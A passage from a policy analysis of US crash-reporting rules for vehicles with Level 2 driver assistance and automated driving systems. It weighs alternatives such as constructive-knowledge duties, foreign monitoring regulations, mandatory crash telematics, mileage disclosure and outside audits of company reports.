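None of this proves that a company has limited its crash data to avoid filing reports. Ford's telematics system limits what the company learns, but Ford could have designed it that way to save on data transmission, or because its engineers had other uses in mind. Ford's staff also found the San Antonio crash on an owners' forum, which a company determined not to learn of crashes would have avoided.

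Tesla's late reports don't fit the theory well either. The theory is that the rule gives companies a reason to avoid receiving crash information, but NHTSA's audit concerns information that Tesla may already have had.

A change in a company's behaviour would be stronger evidence of avoidance if the order could explain it and ordinary business reasons could not. For example, a carmaker might have narrowed the range of crashes that trigger a signal from its cars soon after June 2021, or removed the question about driver assistance from its complaint form. It might receive crash signals from cars sold abroad but not from the same model in the United States. Internal messages could show whether staff had discussed how such choices would affect crash reports.

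The incentive could also affect decisions without leaving such evidence. Suppose engineers propose adding a crash signal to a model that has none. Managers weigh the benefits against the cost of the software, the data transmission and several hundred extra reports a year, and decide to spend the money elsewhere. The company has not deleted any data or narrowed any trigger, and it learns of as many crashes as before. Without the order, the managers might have approved the signal, even if no record shows this.

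## Rules that depend less on what a company happens to learn

When companies must report only the crashes they have notice of, each can decide whether its cars send a crash signal, whether its call centre asks about driver assistance and whether anyone searches its files. The alternative rules address different parts of this process, so how much each would raise a company's capture rate depends on why the rate is low.

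### Treating a company as knowing what it should have found out

Constructive knowledge is already the standard for most consumer products in the United States. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a firm must immediately tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) when it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The CPSC's rules in 16 CFR Part 1115 treat the firm as knowing what a reasonable person in its circumstances would know, including what it would have learned by checking complaints with due care. "Immediately" means within 24 hours, but a firm that is unsure may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. The Consumer Product Safety Act does not cover motor vehicles.

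If NHTSA adopted this rule, a carmaker could no longer stop investigating when a driver reports an air bag deployment but can't remember whether the Level 2 system was on. The carmaker would have to ask further questions and check any data it could reasonably get.

Suppose customers contact the invented firms A and B after 30 percent of their crashes but mention the system in only a third of those contacts, which gives the 10 percent assumed earlier. If both firms had to check whether the system was in use in each of those crashes, and every check succeeded, B's reports would rise from 100 to 300 and A's from 424 to 552. A would then file 1.8 times as many reports as B, instead of 4.2 times.

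The rule would do much less about crashes that nobody mentions to the company. The CPSC's test takes a firm's actual circumstances into account, so a carmaker whose cars send no crash signal can argue that it had nothing to investigate. Ford, for example, had no complaint to check about the San Antonio crash until its staff saw the forum post about it.

Consumer Reports proposed a duty based on what a manufacturer's technology could receive. That would close this gap for carmakers such as Ford, whose cars were already sending other data. But a capability test would place a heavier burden on carmakers with connected cars than on those without them, and it would give companies a reason to limit what their technology can receive. A reasonable-care standard is vague, and a cautious company might respond by reporting many crashes in which the system was off.

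Under 21 CFR Part 803, a medical device manufacturer becomes aware of an event when any of its employees acquires information that reasonably suggests a reportable death, injury or malfunction. It then normally has 30 calendar days to report. Like the General Order, this rule depends on actual knowledge, but it explicitly counts the knowledge of every employee, including production-line workers, whose status NHTSA has left open.

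Once a medical device manufacturer becomes aware of an event, it must investigate and supply whatever it can learn by contacting the person who reported the event or by testing the device. It must also keep a file showing how it decided whether the event was reportable. Hospitals and nursing homes must tell the manufacturer about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, so the manufacturer can learn of them even if the patient doesn't report them. A similar rule for cars might require repair shops to tell the manufacturer when they replace a deployed air bag in a car with a Level 2 system.

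NHTSA could also require companies to report every serious crash of a car with a Level 2 system unless their data showed that the system was off. A company that knew less about its crashes would then have to file more reports instead of fewer. But many of those reports could be irrelevant. Ford considers only about 8 to 14 percent of the crash reports it receives potentially relevant to the General Order, so NHTSA might have to read ten reports from a company with poor data to find one it wanted.

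### Duties to monitor vehicles in service

Rules outside the United States often require the maker to watch how its system performs after sale, and then to report what it finds.

| Rule | What it covers | What the maker must find out | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Level 3 automated lane keeping | Crashes and other safety-relevant incidents that the engaged system causes | In force since 2021 |
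| UN Regulation 171 | Level 2 systems | How safely the system performs in use, as far as is feasible, and whether it contributed to serious occurrences the maker hears of | In force since 2024 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles | Incidents and accidents that the engaged system causes, using data from vehicles and other sources | In force since 2022 |
| UN global technical regulation and UN Regulation 185 | ADS | Real-world performance, through continuous monitoring | Adopted in June 2026 |
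| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Vehicles authorised as self-driving | Whatever the requirements attached to the authorisation specify | Full scheme planned for 2027 |

Regulation 157 also requires the car to record when the system was switched on and off and whether the car detected a collision. Like the data in an event data recorder, this record stays in the car and doesn't alert the maker to a crash.

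Regulation 171, the closest foreign counterpart to the Level 2 part of the General Order, still depends partly on what manufacturers learn. It requires them to notify the approval authority of any safety-critical occurrence "the manufacturer becomes aware of", as quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, so a company that hears of few crashes sends few notifications. Unlike the General Order, the regulation also requires a monitoring programme, and an authority can ask why that programme found so little. The regulation counts the system as involved only if it was on within five seconds of the occurrence, compared with 30 seconds in the General Order. Some of these terms may change, because Regulations 157 and 171 were both on a list of rules that UN negotiators might amend in June 2026, according to the Council of the EU.

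EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires a report within a month on occurrences that need quick attention, and a broader report at least once a year. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act gives the government some of the monitoring work. The transport secretary must arrange to monitor how authorised vehicles perform and can require police forces and local authorities to report incidents. Crash information can therefore reach the regulator without passing through the company. But the Act doesn't cover Level 2 systems, because their drivers remain responsible for driving.

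UN negotiators adopted the two new instruments on 24 June 2026, with the United States voting in favour, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). UN News (2026) describes duties to run an audited safety management system throughout the life of the ADS and to monitor and report its performance continuously. Consumer Reports (2026) listed three layers of reporting in the draft of the global regulation: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on wider trends. The companion regulation, listed as number 185 by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), applies to approvals of cars, buses, trucks and some light vehicles.

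The American vote doesn't put any of this into US law. Under the 1998 agreement on global vehicle rules, a country that votes for a regulation must submit it to its own rulemaking process but may decide not to adopt it. The regulation also doesn't fit well with American law. NHTSA's notice says that a US safety standard must be stated in objective terms and have objective test procedures. The drafts rely more on safety management, the company's safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to a UN session report on GlobalAutoRegs. NHTSA could test whether a car sends a crash message, but it would have more trouble writing an objective test of how well a company monitors its fleet.

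A monitoring duty can raise the capture rate at every point, because an auditor can ask about telematics, call-centre scripts and unsearched databases. It costs more than a reporting duty, since the company has to run the programme and the regulator needs staff who can judge it. A company could formally comply with a well-documented programme that samples too few cars or looks for the wrong events. Outsiders may not be able to detect this, because the reports go to an approval authority rather than into a public file like NHTSA's.

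### The same crash signal from every car

In letters of 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) recommended that NHTSA require every new car capable of Level 2 driving to have a telematics system that notifies the manufacturer of crashes meeting the General Order's criteria. The reason, according to the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, is that nobody can be sure the Level 2 data are complete while some carmakers have no mechanism for learning of crashes.

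A separate recommendation would make event data recorders store whether the driver assistance was available and engaged, what alerts it gave and what faults it had. But only the telematics message would alert the company to a crash.

The second Ford crash that the NTSB investigated, in Philadelphia, suggests that most of the necessary technology already exists. One of the car's telematics programmes recorded nothing from the trip. Another recorded that BlueCruise was in hands-free mode 23 seconds before the impact, within the General Order's window. The car also had Ford's 911 Assist, and a third programme collects information when that feature activates. According to the NTSB, Ford said the emergency operator would have heard an automatic message that a Mach-E had been in a frontal crash and its air bags had deployed. Pennsylvania police knew of no such call, and Ford suggested that it might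 have gone to a centre in New Jersey. Ford's systems could thus report a crash to an operator and record the state of BlueCruise, but no single message gave the company both facts.

A car can't detect everything in the General Order's criteria. It has no way of knowing that a passenger went to hospital an hour later. A workable rule would therefore have to list events that a car can sense, such as these:

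- the deployment of any restraint
- a change of speed large enough to trigger the event data recorder, which under federal rules is about 5 mph within 0.15 seconds
- contact with a pedestrian or cyclist, where the car's sensors can recognise it

The message would give the time, the place, the event and the state of the Level 2 system over the previous 30 seconds. The recorder alone may not cover all 30 seconds. A rule NHTSA issued in December 2024 lengthens the recorder's pre-crash record from 5 seconds to 20, which is still shorter than the General Order's window.

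If firm B's cars had the same signal as firm A's, both firms would file 424 reports and the false difference between them would disappear. Each would still miss 576 of its 1,000 crashes. A common signal based on air bags would also leave pedestrian deaths as poorly covered as before. The lower speed-change trigger would reveal more crashes, but it would also produce many messages about crashes too mild to report.

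Extra reports would cost the companies little. If the signal doubled the 3,704 initial Level 2 reports that NHTSA expects each year, the added labour would cost the whole industry about $940,000 a year, at the agency's estimate of $252.58 a report. The larger costs are modems for cars that lack them and a network connection for the life of the car. When American mobile operators shut down their 3G networks in 2022, many older cars lost their connected services. The recommendation also covers only new cars, so the capture rate would rise slowly unless carmakers added the signal to existing cars by software update.

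A carmaker could weaken the rule by setting a high threshold for sending a message or by letting messages fail unnoticed, so NHTSA would need to set the thresholds itself and check in crash tests that the message is sent. The European Union has required a similar system, eCall, in new car models since 2018. After a severe crash, eCall phones the emergency services and sends a standard set of data. But the data go to an emergency centre, not the manufacturer, and don't include the state of the driver assistance system.

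NHTSA has been reluctant to set such standards. When the NTSB asked for standard data on automated systems, NHTSA (2018) preferred voluntary compliance until the industry agreed on common data elements. In April 2026 the NTSB closed its old recommendations on these data as "unacceptable action" and replaced them. NHTSA told CBT News that it would review the new recommendations.

#### Privacy

With a compulsory signal, Ford owners could no longer stop sharing data and keep using BlueCruise. The signal could also become evidence against the driver, since it would show where the car was and perhaps how fast it was going. Owners have some reason for distrust. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission accused GM of collecting precise location and driving data from customers' cars and selling that data, some of which reached insurers, without proper consent.

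eCall shows how to limit the intrusion. The system stays dormant until a crash and may not track the car in ordinary use. A crash signal for Level 2 cars could work the same way, with the car overwriting its record of the last 30 seconds continuously and sending it only after a trigger. The rule could also forbid the manufacturer to use the message for anything except safety work. This would protect drivers who never crash almost completely. It would do less for those who do, because a court could still order the company to hand the message over.

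The federal Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data in an event data recorder the property of the car's owner or lessee. Others may retrieve the data only with consent or under exceptions such as a court order or a federal safety investigation. A rule requiring cars to send recorder data to the manufacturer automatically would have to fit one of these exceptions or use data from another source in the car.

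### Publishing mileage and notice channels

Publishing mileage would show how much of the gap between companies comes from heavy use, though it would not change any capture rate. Publishing the notice channels would help show how much of the rest comes from companies' uneven knowledge of crashes.

In its comments to NHTSA, IIHS asked for monthly mileage by location from every fleet. The Virginia Department of Transportation (2026) also asked for monthly mileage, along with operating hours and separate totals for driving with the system engaged, but only from commercial ADS operators. It argued that these companies own their vehicles and already track the figures, while carmakers have limited information about private cars after sale. California already requires mileage from ADS operators, and Waymo and Tesla publish national figures voluntarily.

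In May 2026, NHTSA refused to require total fleet mileage in the reports. It wrote that this would change the focus and burdens of the order, which exists to flag possible defects, and that it could ask for mileage during a follow-up investigation. The argument about purpose has some merit. Between June 2025, when the current order took effect, and July 2026, NHTSA's contacts with reporting companies contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls, even though the reports did not include mileage.

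The argument about burden is weaker. If about 110 companies each filed a mileage report every month, and each report took as long as a crash report, the labour would cost around $330,000 a year. NHTSA estimates the labour cost of the whole order at $2.4 million, which may be too high. It received reports of only 787 alleged Level 2 crashes from mid-June to the end of 2025, or about 1,440 a year, well below its forecast. The main difficulty would be for carmakers whose cars don't transmit mileage, because they would need new equipment or would have to estimate the mileage.

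The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained in the same docket that the data lack context because nobody has adjusted them for the number of vehicles or miles driven. This is a good argument for collecting mileage, but the Alliance didn't ask for that.

Fleet size would be easier to obtain than engaged miles, because carmakers know how many cars they sold with each system. NHTSA would have to define engaged miles strictly, or a company could lower its reported crash rate by counting miles driven with the system available but not engaged.

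Outsiders need to know how each company learns of crashes in order to account for the missing ones. NHTSA could publish every source that told a company of a crash instead of only the first, which would give researchers the overlap between sources that capture-recapture requires. It could also publish what makes each car model send a signal, what share of the cars have a working connection, and when either changed. Companies would probably claim some of this as confidential, as Tesla did in its response to the audit. NHTSA has refused confidentiality for most fields on the crash form, and it could do the same here.

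Other comments concerned which crashes should count. Virginia and the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (2026) objected that the order no longer covers minor crashes in which another vehicle hits an ADS vehicle, because a pattern of such crashes may show that the ADS brakes oddly or fails to avoid other vehicles. The Texas Department of Transportation (2026) suggested tiered reporting that prioritizes incidents that block traffic or emergency services, and warned that NHTSA had underestimated the work for small firms. These changes would affect the number of reported crashes but not the share of reportable crashes that companies learn about.

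### Checks from outside the company

All the rules so far rely on the company to count honestly and competently. An outside check compares its reports with a record that the company doesn't control.

Police reports are the most obvious alternative source, but officers can seldom fill in the automation field on the Texas form. They could still record the vehicle identification number, which would let an investigator check whether the model had a Level 2 system and then look for the crash in the company's reports.

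The public cannot do this matching well, because the published files give only the month of a crash and often hide its location. Virginia told NHTSA that these gaps stop states from comparing the reports with police records and finding crashes that companies failed to report. When a narrative is redacted, the other fields often don't help, because they just refer the reader to the narrative. Virginia asked that states receive unredacted reports of crashes within their borders, with limits on their use. NHTSA replied that federal law bars it from giving confidential business information or personal data to state governments.

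Insurance claims cover many crashes that police never see. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an affiliate of IIHS, already uses vehicle identification numbers to match claims to cars' features. Claims don't show whether the Level 2 system was on, so they can't identify a particular missing report. But comparing claims with reports would show NHTSA which company to question. If one carmaker filed 30 General Order reports for every 1,000 injury claims on its Level 2 cars and another filed two, the first might have a worse system or drivers who use it more, or the second might not be learning about many of its crashes. Owner complaints to the agency are too few for such a comparison, as the Autopilot investigation showed.

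In May 2026 NHTSA said it already checks police reports, news stories and owner complaints for missing crashes. It did not say how many records it checks or how many missing crashes it finds, so nobody can calculate a capture rate from this work.

NHTSA could estimate a company's capture rate from a random sample of crashes. Suppose it sampled 400 police-reported crashes in which an air bag fired in one carmaker's Level 2 cars, and retrieved data showing that the system was on in 40 of them. If the company had reported 12 of those 40 before NHTSA asked about them, its capture rate for such crashes would be about 30 percent, with a plausible range of 18 to 45 percent. Narrowing the range to five percentage points either side would take about 320 crashes with the system on, which would mean examining about 3,200 cars. That would be expensive, but even the smaller sample would distinguish a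 company that learns of most of its crashes from one that learns of few.

#### NHTSA's refusal of independent verification

Some commenters wanted outsiders to verify the reports. The Box Commons, for example, proposed independent third-party assessment of ADS vehicles. NHTSA answered that verification was unnecessary for now because it would delay information the agency needs while the evidence is fresh, it would add to the burden, and reports are only one of the agency's sources. NHTSA also ruled that new design requirements, such as cryptographic audit ledgers, were outside the scope of a reporting framework.

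The point about delay is convincing if verification has to come before a report, but an audit a year later wouldn't affect the five-day deadline. NHTSA's own audit of Tesla is an example. An auditor could compare a company's complaint files and server logs with its reports, and would catch crashes that the company knew of and left out. But an audit of files can't find a crash that never entered them, so it can supplement a crash signal but not replace one.

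#### Lower penalties for companies that find their own mistakes

A company that suspects an old database contains unreported crashes has a reason not to search it, because it could find violations that NHTSA might never discover. The Environmental Protection Agency deals with a similar problem by waiving the part of a penalty that reflects the seriousness of a violation if the company finds the violation through routine audits, discloses it within 21 days and meets certain other conditions. A company that finds the violation some other way can still get a 75 percent reduction.

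The penalty reduction needed depends on the chance of discovery. If NHTSA has a 10 percent chance of finding the missed crashes, a company that never searches faces an expected penalty of 10 percent of the full amount. Searching and reporting is cheaper only if the reduction exceeds 90 percent. If random audits raised the chance to 30 percent, a reduction of just over 70 percent would be enough. The calculation leaves out two other reasons to come forward, the criminal risk of hiding crashes that a search has revealed and the defects that a search might help to fix.

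A discount could also reward a company that lets its data pile up for two years and then searches them once. NHTSA could prevent this by limiting the discount to companies that search on a regular schedule and report before the agency asks.

### What a federal rule could require

NHTSA's refusals in May 2026 were partly procedural. The agency was renewing an existing collection and didn't want to change its scope. It said commenters might have another chance if it proposes a rule to codify the order, and it was still developing that proposal in July 2026.

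The rule could become broader or narrower. The Alliance argues that reporting requirements covering most new cars need a full rulemaking, and it would support a national data repository if federal law barred states and cities from requiring separate reports. It also wants the 30-second window cut to five seconds, to match Regulation 171. NHTSA has kept 30 seconds for now but will reconsider that in the rulemaking. A shorter window would make fewer crashes reportable without helping anyone learn more about them. Virginia warned that if the federal requirements shrink, more states may create their own.

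The rule's legal basis will also matter. When Congress created early warning reporting in 2000, it barred NHTSA from using that rule to demand records of information a manufacturer doesn't possess. NHTSA issued the General Order under a different provision, which lets it require any person to file reports or answer specific questions. The restriction therefore doesn't apply directly, but carmakers would probably cite it against a duty to report crashes they had never heard of. NHTSA would have a stronger legal position if it required the crash signal through a vehicle safety standard, because the manufacturer would then possess the information and the existing definition of notice would cover it.
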